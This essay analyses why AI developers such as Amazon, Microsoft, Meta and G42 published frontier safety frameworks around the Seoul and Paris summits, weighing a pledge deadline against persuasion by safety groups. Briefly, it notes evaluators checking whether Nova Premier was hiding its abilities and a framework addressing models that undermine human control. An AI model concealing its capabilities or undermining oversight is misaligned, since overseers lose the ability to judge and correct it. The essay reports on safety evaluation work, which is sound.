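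Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, thought every company's reply was inadequate but some were much better than others. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The top three were also the first three companies to publish frameworks, in that order. This fits the idea that the early publishers acted on views they already held, although Soares already knew that Anthropic had a policy and that OpenAI was writing one. The ranking did not match the order in which the other three published. Meta, ranked last, published before Microsoft and probably before Amazon. The three published only days apart, so their order means little, but it is what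 one would expect if a common deadline mattered more than enthusiasm.

In 2023, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft only described their existing work, despite a public request, a summit and rivals responding to the same request. They published frameworks after they had promised to do so by a set date. This is better evidence for the pledge's influence than the February cluster is, because it compares the same companies before and after the pledge. It doesn't isolate the pledge's effect, since by 2025 the companies also had more capable models, several published frameworks to copy and more official guidance.

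Google DeepMind and OpenAI received the same request and had not pledged to publish by a set date either. Both were already preparing policies. Google DeepMind published its policy 203 days after the replies came out, and OpenAI published after 52 days.

### Google DeepMind before Seoul and Paris

Google DeepMind began the underlying research before there were any AI safety summits, so a summit cannot explain why the work began. When the framework appeared in May 2024, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the company had been working on "early warning" systems for over a year. That means the work started before Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023.

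The Seoul summit can explain the day of publication. Albergotti, who had an exclusive statement from Google DeepMind, also reported that the company would discuss the framework in Seoul the following week. The document was only six pages long, and Dragan and colleagues called it exploratory and aimed to put it fully into practice only by early 2025. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader hoped that the company had rushed to get something out before the summit, because otherwise the result was disappointing. If it did rush, even a developer with its own safety research team and more than a year of relevant work published early because of the summit.

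The announcement also shows a trace of government influence. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for the idea. This wording suggests that officials had helped make the idea respectable, though it may only have been a courtesy before a summit that Britain was co-hosting.

Google had already kept its promise to publish a framework when it released the second version on 4 February 2025. The new version added recommended levels of security against theft for each dangerous capability. It required a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the risks were acceptably low, before general release of a model with a capability that people could misuse to cause severe harm. It also addressed models that might deliberately undermine human control, a risk the Seoul pledge does not specifically mention.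 In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called the pledge an important step and said it hoped the update would contribute to it. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) linked the release to the coming Paris summit.

Google DeepMind released one of the frameworks published in the eight days before the Paris summit, although it had already published a first version, and the new framework went well beyond the pledge. The company's own schedule may also explain the date, since it had set early 2025 as its target for putting the first version into practice and reported having used it on Gemini 2.0. Summits look like the stronger influence, because the first version also came out days before one. The next two versions, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates to September 2025 and April 2026, did not come out just before a summit.

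The other two early companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not publish revised frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. Three days before it opened, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report prepared for the summit, but said it would publish its revised framework later in the year. Anthropic revised its policy on 15 October 2024, 118 days before the summit opened, and again on 31 March 2025, 49 days after it opened, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

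One of the three established companies therefore published a framework in the final eight days. If one in three is the chance that a convinced company does so, and a company under pressure has a 0.9 chance as before, the probability that a company publishing in those days was under pressure is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.33) = 73%

This figure falls between the earlier estimates of 56% and 82%. Unlike the first frameworks of 2023 and 2024, these three cases do not leave out companies that would have waited for Paris. But revising a framework is a different decision from writing a first one, and three companies is a very small sample, so the figure is only a rough guide.

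### Naver and Magic, with months to spare

Naver, the South Korean internet company, published its framework within a month of signing the Seoul pledge but did not mention the pledge in its announcement. It presented the framework as part of its plan to sell "sovereign AI", systems built around a particular country's language and culture, and its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, linked further work on the framework to expansion abroad. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* also mentioned the global market in its headline and called the framework the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

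On this account, Naver's managers wanted a framework because they believed it would help them sell AI to foreign governments and companies. This counts as persuasion, but the safety community deserves little credit for it. The partners Naver named were all Korean: Seoul National University, its AI policy initiative and the research university KAIST. Naver described them as partners in its safety work generally, and did not say that any had advised on the framework. It mentioned the Frontier Model Forum and the government AI safety institutes only as bodies it planned to work with.

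Imitation probably played a part too. Naver promised to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, and suggested computing power as a way to measure the increase. Google DeepMind had published a very similar rule 31 days earlier. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* summarised that rule as testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The match in both numbers is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the companies may have shared an unpublished source.

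As a large Korean company, Naver also had obvious reasons to please a government that was co-hosting the Seoul summit, and could expect more attention at home than abroad. But Samsung Electronics was in the same position, signed the same pledge and has no framework on METR's list. Naver had already done some of the groundwork, including adopting AI principles in 2021 and an internal ethics review process in 2022. The summit may have led Naver to publish sooner a framework it was already well placed to write. Naver has since published a successor, in 2026, in which it called the 2024 framework a "Beta".

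Magic is the clearest case of a company acting without having promised to, because it published its policy before it signed the pledge. METR mentioned the policy in a footnote to its August 2024 comparison of frameworks, which confirms the order even if Zhu's date of 2 July is slightly off. METR described a commitment not to deploy advanced coding models until Magic had tested them for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place. It did not say there who had advised Magic or why the company had acted. The argument that Magic was persuaded therefore rests on the lack of obvious pressure, which is much weaker evidence than a named adviser or an early draft would be.

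One mundane explanation for Magic's early publication is its size. A start-up needs fewer people to approve a document than Amazon or Microsoft does, and a promise about future models is easy to make while those models are some way off. But small companies, like the 30-person one Painter described, can also find frameworks harder to adopt.

Pressure could also have come from SB 1047, a bill California was considering in mid-2024, which would have required developers to assess the dangers of large models before training them. Albergotti thought Google DeepMind's framework was the first he had seen that might make compliance possible. The governor later vetoed the bill, but a Californian AI company writing a safety policy that summer had reason to follow its progress, even if the company's models might have been too small for the bill to cover.

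When Magic signed the Seoul pledge the following February, it committed to publishing a framework it had already published. OpenAI was in a similar position in May 2024, when it said the commitments matched steps it had already taken. If a company already had a framework when it signed, its signature is not evidence of pressure to write one.

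## Amazon: a deadline document with outside advice

Amazon most likely published its Frontier Model Safety Framework on 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit opened. On the first page, the company linked the framework to the Seoul pledge and thanked METR for feedback, which is some evidence for both the pressure and persuasion explanations. Amazon's actions before and after that date are more informative.

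| Date | What Amazon did | Distance from the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Made voluntary safety commitments at the White House | 19 months before |
| October 2023 | Answered the British government's request for safety policies | 15 months before |
| May 2024 | Joined the Frontier Model Forum and signed the Seoul pledge | Nearly 9 months before |
| December 2024 | Launched its Nova models | About 10 weeks before |
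| 9 February 2025 (probable) | Published its framework | 1 day before |
| July 2025 | Reported on tests of Nova Premier under the framework | 5 months after |
| January 2026 | Reported on tests of Nova 2.0 Lite under the framework | 11 months after |

### From the White House to Paris

Amazon was one of seven companies that promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models for serious risks before release. That promise did not require capability thresholds, and Amazon offered none when the British government asked about them three months later.

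In May 2024, Amazon signed the Seoul pledge and, at about the same time, joined the Frontier Model Forum along with Meta. The Forum required new members to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in their development. It did not require a framework, and Microsoft, a founding member, had none. But membership put Amazon and Meta in regular contact with the three companies that had already published frameworks.

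That contact poorly explains the February date. Microsoft had belonged to the Forum since 2023 but did not publish until February 2025, and G42 and xAI, which were not members, published in the same eight days. All five companies had signed the Seoul pledge.

David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, spoke for the company on both occasions. According to AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech*, he said the Seoul pledge was in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. He added that companies should be open about how they were honouring their global commitments. This suggests that Amazon's legal and policy staff thought the company would have to account for the pledge, although such executives usually speak for companies on government pledges, whatever the researchers think.

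Amazon released the first Nova models without a framework, which is some evidence against the idea that a new model prompted it to publish one. Nova Premier, the most capable model in the family, followed at the end of April 2025. Amazon may have wanted a framework in place by then, but an April release did not require publication by 9 February.

### Fixing the day

Zhu dates the framework to 9 February, but that date may come from the file name, which contains "2-7-final-2-9". Zhu took the first versions of Meta's, G42's, Microsoft's and xAI's frameworks from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, but took Amazon's from the company's own site.

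Even if the numbers in the name are dates, they could be the dates of a late legal review or of an upload of a text that had barely changed for weeks. They also don't show when Amazon started writing.

Amazon researchers Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) also wrote, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, that the company published the framework "as part of the Paris AI summit". That fits either 9 or 10 February, and an error of one day would not affect the argument about cause.

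### The pledge and the thank-you

Amazon introduced its framework as "Consistent with Amazon's endorsement of the Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Read strictly, this means only that the framework agrees with the pledge. Amazon's later blog post, *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*, goes a little further by applying the same phrase to the framework's publication. Amazon also gave an internal reason, its leadership principle that success and scale bring broad responsibility. It already had that principle in 2023, when it had no framework, so this can't explain the timing.

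Near the end of the same introduction, Amazon wrote that it was "grateful to METR" for "feedback during the development of this Framework". This is good evidence that the two were in contact before publication. The word "feedback" also suggests that Amazon already had a draft or at least a plan, in which case it had probably decided to write a framework before METR commented. But METR may have argued for a framework much earlier, and Amazon may have thanked it only for the later help.

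Amazon thanked METR without saying when they were in contact or which suggestions it accepted. Even an unconvinced company that only wanted to keep its promise would have reason to consult METR, because METR knew what a respectable framework looked like and critics might go easier on a document it had seen. Anthropic gave a stronger acknowledgement, crediting METR's predecessor with originating the whole approach.

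### What METR offered developers

Amazon could have used some of METR's help without contacting METR. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by September 2024 METR had set out five main components that a framework should include and had reviewed the common elements of existing frameworks. Amazon's staff could have written a passable framework from these documents and the Seoul text.

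METR also publishes example frameworks that a company can adapt. One of them, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), is written as if by an imaginary developer, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR placed it in the public domain. Amazon cannot have worked from this version, which dates from August 2025 and draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Private advice went further, and by the time of the Paris summit METR was already giving it to many companies, including G42.

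METR also contributed to the pressure. It posted its public list of companies with frameworks on 8 February, probably the day before Amazon published, and the list later included the signatories that had published nothing. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement, but critics could easily find a company missing from the list. Contact with METR is therefore not clear evidence of persuasion, because a company could have valued its advice and also wanted to be on its list by Monday.

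### Where the advice may have shown

In its March 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements that it had identified in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found eight of them in Amazon's framework. The missing one was a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready. Amazon promised only to hold back deployment. The Seoul pledge and the original scheme from METR, which advised Amazon, both covered development as well, so Amazon committed to less than either on one of the most demanding points.

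Amazon's framework went beyond the pledge in other places. Amazon committed to publishing information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. If a model exceeds a threshold, the evaluators must tell the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon also set a threshold for automated AI research, which the pledge does not mention. That threshold is very high, because a model must be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks to meet it.

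The Frontier Model Forum's influence on Amazon's framework is easier to see than METR's. Amazon cites a Forum brief for its two-stage testing, which first finds the limits of a model's dangerous abilities and then checks whether the safeguards hold. It cites the same brief on "uplift", meaning how much a model improves people's ability to carry out an attack. So other companies influenced at least some of the wording through the Forum, whatever METR contributed in private.

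Three of the framework's eight pages describe security practices that Amazon already had, from background checks to guarded data centres. Amazon could therefore have written the rest fairly quickly, which makes it more plausible that it took nearly nine months because it had no reason to finish sooner, rather than because the work was difficult.

### New teams and other contacts

New staff seem unlikely to have persuaded Amazon to write a framework. The most obvious candidates are the staff of its AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, which the company announced in December 2024. The framework names the lab as one of Amazon's investments in safety research, but the lab's main job was to build AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The framework also came out two months after the announcement, a short time for a new team to win over a company of Amazon's size, draft the document, obtain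 METR's comments and get senior approval.

The people who later applied the framework came from an older group. Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team wrote *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite*, with Rahul Gupta among the authors. In *Building trust into AI*, an Amazon article, Gupta says he and his researchers had worked in the division behind the Alexa voice assistant, where they wrote responsible AI policies and measured how well those policies worked. Amazon drew on that experience when it began building its own large models. An individual hire may still have mattered, but Amazon credits none in the framework.

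Anthropic is a more plausible influence on Amazon than the San Francisco lab. It was the developer most committed to frameworks and published the first one in September 2023. That month Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Amazon later invested another $4 billion and became its primary training partner. Yet Amazon's reply to the British government, only a month after the first investment, shows no sign of Anthropic's influence. The relationship may have made Amazon more comfortable with the idea of a framework, but it had lasted well over a year by the time Amazon published one. Amazon's promise, which fell due on 10 February, explains publication on 9 February much better than either Anthropic or the lab does.

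### Whether Amazon used the framework

The best evidence against purely symbolic adoption came five months after the summit, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested the model in the framework's three risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. They judged the model safe to release and linked that verdict to commitments they said Amazon had made at the Paris summit. Amazon had made those commitments in Seoul, but the wording shows that its testers also associated the framework with the Paris summit.

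For weapons, the researchers first used standard question sets. On 108 questions about finding errors in laboratory procedures, Nova Premier scored 48%, up from 34% for the earlier Nova Pro. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each answer without knowing the others' scores. Nova Premier directly answered 78 of the prompts, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the biological threshold.

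The cyber tests had no outside reviewer. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro, but did no better overall on 40 practical hacking challenges. Amazon's own security teams also tried to use it to write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities, and judged that it was below the threshold.

For automated research, Amazon gave the model open-ended machine-learning tasks and ran 100 rounds of simulations in which several copies of it worked together or competed. Other AI models flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. METR examined the simulation logs and the full records of six research tasks. It found that every solution either did not work or performed much worse than the reference solution, and agreed that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold. Because safety filters were running during the simulations, METR recommended repeating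 some tests without them to rule out that the model was hiding its abilities.

Amazon did much more than keep a document on its website. It applied its own thresholds, brought in outsiders for two of the three areas and published some unflattering results. But the report came out after Nova Premier's release, so it does not show what senior managers knew when they approved the launch. The model also crossed no threshold, so Amazon never had to choose between following the framework and releasing a product.

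The next evaluation, of Nova 2.0 Lite, was more demanding. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model meaningfully improved the planning of radiological attacks, although it stayed below the overall weapons threshold. Krishna and colleagues reported that Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. METR again reviewed the research tests. In this case the process Amazon had promised changed a product, if only slightly. Amazon also told the OECD, in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, that it uses its own safety framework to define and classify the risks of its Nova models.

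Under the illustrative odds used earlier, a company that published in the final eight days and then maintained its framework had a 39% chance of having acted under pressure. That figure is probably too low for Amazon. The calculation leaves out 2023, when the company received a request without a deadline and produced no framework. It also treats upkeep as a sign of conviction, but Amazon had commercial reasons to publish safety tests. Its blog post on Nova Premier reported that the security firm ActiveFence had flagged 12.0% of the model's responses, compared with 20.6% and 22.4% for two rival models. Such results can help Amazon sell AI to other businesses. The July report also appeared only weeks before EU duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Amazon may well have come to value its framework by then, but without the Paris deadline it would probably have published later, if at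 all.

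## Microsoft and Meta: frameworks presented as keeping a promise

Meta published its framework on Monday 3 February 2025. Microsoft followed on Saturday 8 February, two days before the Paris summit opened. Both frameworks mention the Seoul pledge near the start. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states in its second sentence that it "has its genesis" in the pledge. Meta (2025) opened its framework with the words "In line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" and used a similar phrase in the blog post announcing it.

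### What a stated motive is worth

A company might cite the pledge even if it was not the reason for publishing, because companies choose their explanations with an audience in mind. Citing it made Microsoft and Meta look reliable and gave two governments a success to point to, with no downside for either company. Google DeepMind praised the pledge too, although it had published its own framework before the pledge was made. Meta's phrase "in line with", like Amazon's "consistent with", means only that the framework and the pledge agree.

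Microsoft's wording is better evidence because it is about cause and isn't very flattering. The company could have told a more impressive story by presenting its framework as the next step in the work of its joint review board with OpenAI, but it left out the board and credited a promise. Microsoft gave the same account four months after the deadline in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), writing that the framework "originated from" the commitments.

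Suppose a company that published because of the pledge is three times as likely to write this way as one that would have published anyway. A 50% probability that the pledge was the reason then rises to 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. The factor of three is a guess, but a factor close to one would be hard to defend.

Microsoft still didn't explain why it kept the promise, and it could have written the same sentence whatever the reason. It may have feared criticism, its lawyers may treat any signed commitment as one the company must honour, or staff may have used the promise to win executives' approval.

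### A forecast made the day Meta published

On 3 February Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised the reception of the Seoul pledge, predicted that companies would publish several more frameworks within the week to appear to be meeting the Seoul commitments before the deadline.

He was right. G42, Microsoft and xAI all published within the week, Amazon probably did too, and Cohere may have. METR seems to list frameworks in order of publication, and it puts Cohere's between G42's and Microsoft's. The order isn't fully reliable, because METR lists Magic ahead of Naver, which published first.

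A forecast like this is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to the dates afterwards. Stein-Perlman named the week before he knew what would happen in it, so he could not have chosen it to fit the dates.

His prediction can be tested using only what he could have known at the time. Three late adopters (Naver, Magic and Meta) had published in the 258 days since the Seoul announcement. At that rate, the expected number of new frameworks in the next seven days was λ = 7 × 3/258, or about 0.08. If publications arrived at random, the chance of at least three was

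P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 12,000. This again assumes that the companies chose their dates independently, which they probably didn't.

The forecast was also fairly easy to make, because the deadline was public and eleven of the sixteen original signatories had still published nothing. Someone who followed the companies closely might have heard about drafts. A bolder forecast, that every signatory would meet the deadline, would have been wrong, because six of the eleven have never published a framework that METR counts.

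Stein-Perlman predicted both a burst of publications and the motive behind it, but the dates confirm only the burst. Judging whether Microsoft and Meta were keeping up appearances requires looking at what they had done before the pledge, what they wrote and what they did next.

### What else could have moved Microsoft

Microsoft needed less persuading than Amazon or Meta. In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models, which would be far more demanding than a voluntary framework. It was also preparing to have outside experts test any such models it might train, including for biosecurity and cybersecurity dangers. But it did not publish a framework for another fifteen months.

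Several influences could have led it to write one, but few of them fit the date:

| Possible influence | When it began | Distance from publication on 8 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint review board with OpenAI | 2021 | More than 3 years before |
| Founding of the Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | About 18 months before |
| OpenAI's published framework | December 2023 | Nearly 14 months before |
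| Hiring of Mustafa Suleyman | March 2024 | Nearly 11 months before |
| Seoul pledge | May 2024 | Nearly 9 months before, with a deadline 2 days after |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 6 months after |

Microsoft's framework uses much the same four risk grades, and the same rule for release, that OpenAI had published in December 2023. Microsoft could have adapted them at any time in the next 418 days, so imitation explains the framework's structure much better than its timing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the framework mentions three times, also does little to explain the timing.

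Suleyman is the most obvious hire who could have persuaded Microsoft to write a framework. He co-founded DeepMind and then Inflection AI, and joined Microsoft before the pledge to run its consumer AI division. But the framework doesn't mention him, and most of the people in charge of AI governance at Microsoft were there before him. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, led its Responsible AI Council in October 2023 and still did in June 2025.

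A different part of the company is responsible for the framework. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews any changes to it. In Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, she recounted leading the delegation to Paris and cited the framework as an example of a company's own internal governance. This is consistent with policy staff having prepared the framework for a summit, but the same staff would probably have handled it whatever the reason for writing it.

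Microsoft's own models can't explain the date. The main ones in its June 2025 report were the Phi family, small models designed to run cheaply, sometimes on a user's own device. The framework requires a first check of any model that Microsoft is optimising for frontier capabilities, or whose initial training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A model then needs the full assessment only if it goes beyond the existing frontier. Microsoft noted in the framework that it built many of its models for speed and efficiency rather than frontier capabilities. OpenAI supplied the more powerful models in Microsoft's products and had its own framework for them.

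In February 2025, the framework required little of Microsoft that would have delayed a product, so the promise was easy to keep. Such a framework would have suited a company that wanted only to be seen keeping its promise, but it would also have suited one planning to build larger models. Microsoft's hiring of Suleyman suggests that it had such plans.

A more serious rival explanation is that Microsoft was preparing for regulation. Its June report listed the framework among new policies set up partly to comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act. The Act's first duties took effect on 2 February 2025, six days before Microsoft published, but they covered staff training and banned uses such as social scoring. Its duties for general-purpose models didn't start until August, so the Act gave Microsoft a reason to have a framework by the summer, but not to publish one on a Saturday in February.

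The document also shows signs of haste. The change log dates the first version "[8] February 2025", and drafters often put square brackets around details they have yet to confirm. The security section repeats a paragraph about protecting the infrastructure, the model and the system. Such errors also occur in documents written without a deadline, but they fit the other evidence. Microsoft said in a later policy paper that it had announced the framework during the Paris summit, so it evidently associated the two.

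Microsoft seems to have already accepted most of the argument for frameworks and to have published one because it had promised to do so by a set date. Without the pledge, EU law would probably have led it to write something similar within the year.

### Meta's framework and its case for open release

Meta had more to lose from a framework because it releases its main models openly. It publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Meta can't take back a model that turns out to be dangerous.

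Meta announced its framework in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), where it mentioned the Seoul pledge in one clause and discussed open release at much greater length. It wrote that open-sourcing AI "is not optional" and was essential to American leadership in technology, economic growth and national security. In the framework itself, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly.

Yet Meta also agreed to limits. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of its listed threat scenarios, such as a small group producing a known biological weapon, Meta rates it "high" and won't release it. If the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and no safeguard can prevent this, Meta rates it "critical" and stops development. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for binding AI rules in the United States, called this a refreshing concession from a company known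 for promoting open-source AI. It added that publication wasn't entirely voluntary, because Meta had promised in Seoul to set such thresholds. Since the concession went against Meta's public position, the pledge is a more likely reason for it than enthusiasm inside the company.

Meta kept the concession narrow. It says a model uniquely enables a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. It measures how much a model helps an attacker by comparing it with existing resources, including other AI models. If a rival had already released a model that gives useful advice on making a pathogen, a Meta model that gave equally good advice might add little by this measure, and Meta could rate it "moderate" and release it. Meta could therefore publish more dangerous models as those already available became more dangerous. The Center for AI Policy also asked whether a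 model could count as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing.

Meta's framework has other loopholes. It considers only outcomes that nobody can currently achieve with existing tools, and it promises to secure a critical model against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". These limits don't affect how complete the framework looks on a checklist. METR finds all nine of its common elements in both Meta's framework and Microsoft's, one more than in Amazon's.

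One would expect this from a company that wanted to satisfy each paragraph of the pledge while giving up as little as possible. But a company that sincerely believed open release did more good than harm might have written much the same thing. Meta stated that belief in the framework, where it promised to weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks unless the model reached the critical level.

### Unnamed experts and later changes at Meta

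Neither company credited any outsider the way Amazon credited METR. Microsoft thanked unnamed "internal and external experts" for advice on which dangerous capabilities to track. Meta referred to outside experts at least six times in its framework, usually with a qualification such as "where relevant" or "when appropriate", but named none of them. Most of these references are to experts who help Meta imagine attacks or test models, not to experts who advised it to have a framework.

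This doesn't rule out private contact, whether with METR or through the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft's testers had started using Vivaria, a METR tool for testing models, in their cybersecurity exercises, but using METR's software is very weak evidence that METR had persuaded Microsoft.

Meta didn't present its framework as a change of mind either, but said it built on the processes that had guided its research and products over the years. Meta also said that the catastrophic outcomes it listed did not reflect what its current models could do, so an urgent danger from an existing model can't explain the date. Meta may have wanted a framework ready for Llama 4, its next major model, but that model came out in April 2025, so Meta could have published the framework up to two months later.

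Clearer signs of change came in April 2026, when Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a version of the framework that the company called significantly updated and more rigorous, along with safety work on a new model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a much easier test for a dangerous model to meet. Meta also promised to review the framework at least once a year.

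By then Meta had a team working on preparedness, red teaming and alignment, which co-wrote the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). In July the same team reported in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that an updated model had reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Meta had now applied its thresholds to a model that crossed one, which Amazon had not had to do with Nova Premier.

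The team belongs to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta created in mid-2025, so it cannot have been the reason for the February 2025 framework. Staff and a more capable model are good explanations for the second version, which came fourteen months later. Legal duties had also begun by then, so the revision is weaker evidence that Meta had become convinced. There is no public evidence that people inside the company had changed their minds before the Paris summit.

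### Meta's refusal of the EU code

On 18 July 2025 Meta said it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and reports his view that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Companies could expect more legal certainty if they signed and more inspections if they didn't.

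Five months after keeping the voluntary commitment it made to governments in Seoul, Meta turned down another, the EU's code. One difference is that Meta had already made a promise in Seoul but had made none about the code, and critics can more easily attack a company for breaking a promise than for declining to make one. Another is that the Seoul signatories chose their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether a model had reached them, whereas the EU's AI Office would have had a say in whether Meta was following the code.

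This suggests that Meta yields to public criticism only when it has to change little in response. Meta refused the code even though refusing was certain to bring criticism and closer inspection. If embarrassment was enough to make Meta publish a framework in February, that was probably because it could write one that barely affected its plans for open release.

The refusal is weaker evidence about whether Meta believed in frameworks. The code also covered copyright and transparency, and Kaplan said he shared the concerns of European businesses that had criticised it. A company can think a safety framework worthwhile and still dislike a regulator's version. Meta also still had to comply with the Act itself, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect two weeks later, so refusing the code affected only how it would comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan,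 2026) reports that from August 2026 the European Commission could inspect models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover.

On the day Meta refused to sign the code, Reuters (2025) reported that Microsoft was likely to sign it, and Microsoft later did. The two companies had also differed in 2023, when Microsoft favoured licensing for powerful models and Meta offered no policy for its future ones. Yet in February 2025 they published frameworks within five days of each other. In these three cases, they acted alike only when they had made the same promise with the same deadline. The comparison is imperfect because the code demanded more than the pledge did, but a shared change of outlook would be a poor explanation for why they published so close together.

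## G42: a framework written with safety organisations

No other late adopter has acknowledged as much help from the safety community as G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group. G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. In its press release, G42 (2025) first recalled that it had signed the Seoul pledge, and later credited METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, with helping to shape the framework. Cabral, in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework*, called the framework a culmination of the pledge. G42 also had reason to look careful because it needed American chips and the American government's goodwill.

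### What the advisers contributed

The parties describe the advisers' role in different ways. G42's press release calls it support, while its online summary of the framework says G42 worked "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, discloses that their organisation contributed to the process of writing it. In an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder said "We co-wrote" it (Campos, 2025). He was introducing SaferAI to an audience, which gave him some reason to play up its part. The researchers had some reason to play it down because they were scoring G42's framework against those of its rivals. Even their account describes a larger role than the feedback for which Amazon thanked METR.

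The advice had its clearest recorded effect on the list of dangers. G42 wrote in the framework that it had first considered several areas, including biological risks, cybersecurity and "autonomous operations in specialized fields". It then worked with METR and SaferAI to refine the list, giving priority to capabilities with a large potential impact that it could feasibly measure. G42 set thresholds only for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. It left autonomous operation and large-scale manipulation as possible later additions, although it said in its press release that the thresholds also covered autonomous decision-making.

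The best-documented result of the advice was probably a shorter list of dangers. The list omitted automated AI research, which METR's policy director considers central, so a framework without a threshold for it may still have had METR's help.

The thresholds could have come from many sources. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design much more damaging ones. OpenAI had used a similar test in 2023. A G42 model that reaches either threshold needs the second of four levels of deployment safeguards and the second of four levels of security. G42 must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't provide the security, and restrict the model's release if it can't provide the deployment safeguards. METR found all nine of its common elements in G42's framework, but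 it also found all nine in Microsoft's, in which Microsoft thanked no outside adviser by name.

The governance section is better evidence of SaferAI's influence. G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. It also promised yearly internal and external audits of its compliance with the framework. SaferAI's work draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where such arrangements are common. Its researchers found no other developer among the twelve with a formal risk committee of managers. The Seoul pledge committed companies to assigning responsibilities and resources, but not to creating a board or hiring auditors.

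These features may have had other sources. Anthropic had already promised roughly annual outside reviews, and G42, which had its own head of technology risk, may not have needed a nonprofit to suggest a committee. Still, G42 said that its advisers had helped to shape the governance arrangements, and those arrangements match what one of the advisers specialises in. No other late framework has passages that match a named adviser's specialism so closely.

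The framework probably required little of G42 in the short run. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public tests than another company's model that is definitively below that threshold. G42 was best known for the Arabic language model Jais, and a company some way behind the leaders could use this rule to avoid most of the more expensive testing. G42 also put off defining the measures for the highest level of safeguards until its models needed the level below.

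### When the collaboration began

In their public accounts, G42 and SaferAI don't say when their collaboration began or who approached whom. The Seoul pledge can only have prompted G42 to seek advice if the advisers became involved after May 2024. If they were already talking to G42 before then, they may have influenced its decision to sign.

| Date | Event | Distance from publication |
|---|---|---|
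| 2023 | G42 reportedly agrees with the US Commerce Department to scale back in China | More than a year before |
| 16 April 2024 | G42 and Microsoft announce Microsoft's investment | 296 days before |
| 21 May 2024 | G42 signs the Seoul pledge | 261 days before |
| July and August 2024 | Researchers release three of the tests that G42 names in its framework | About 6 months before |
| 13 January 2025 | The US government issues new limits on chip exports | 24 days before |
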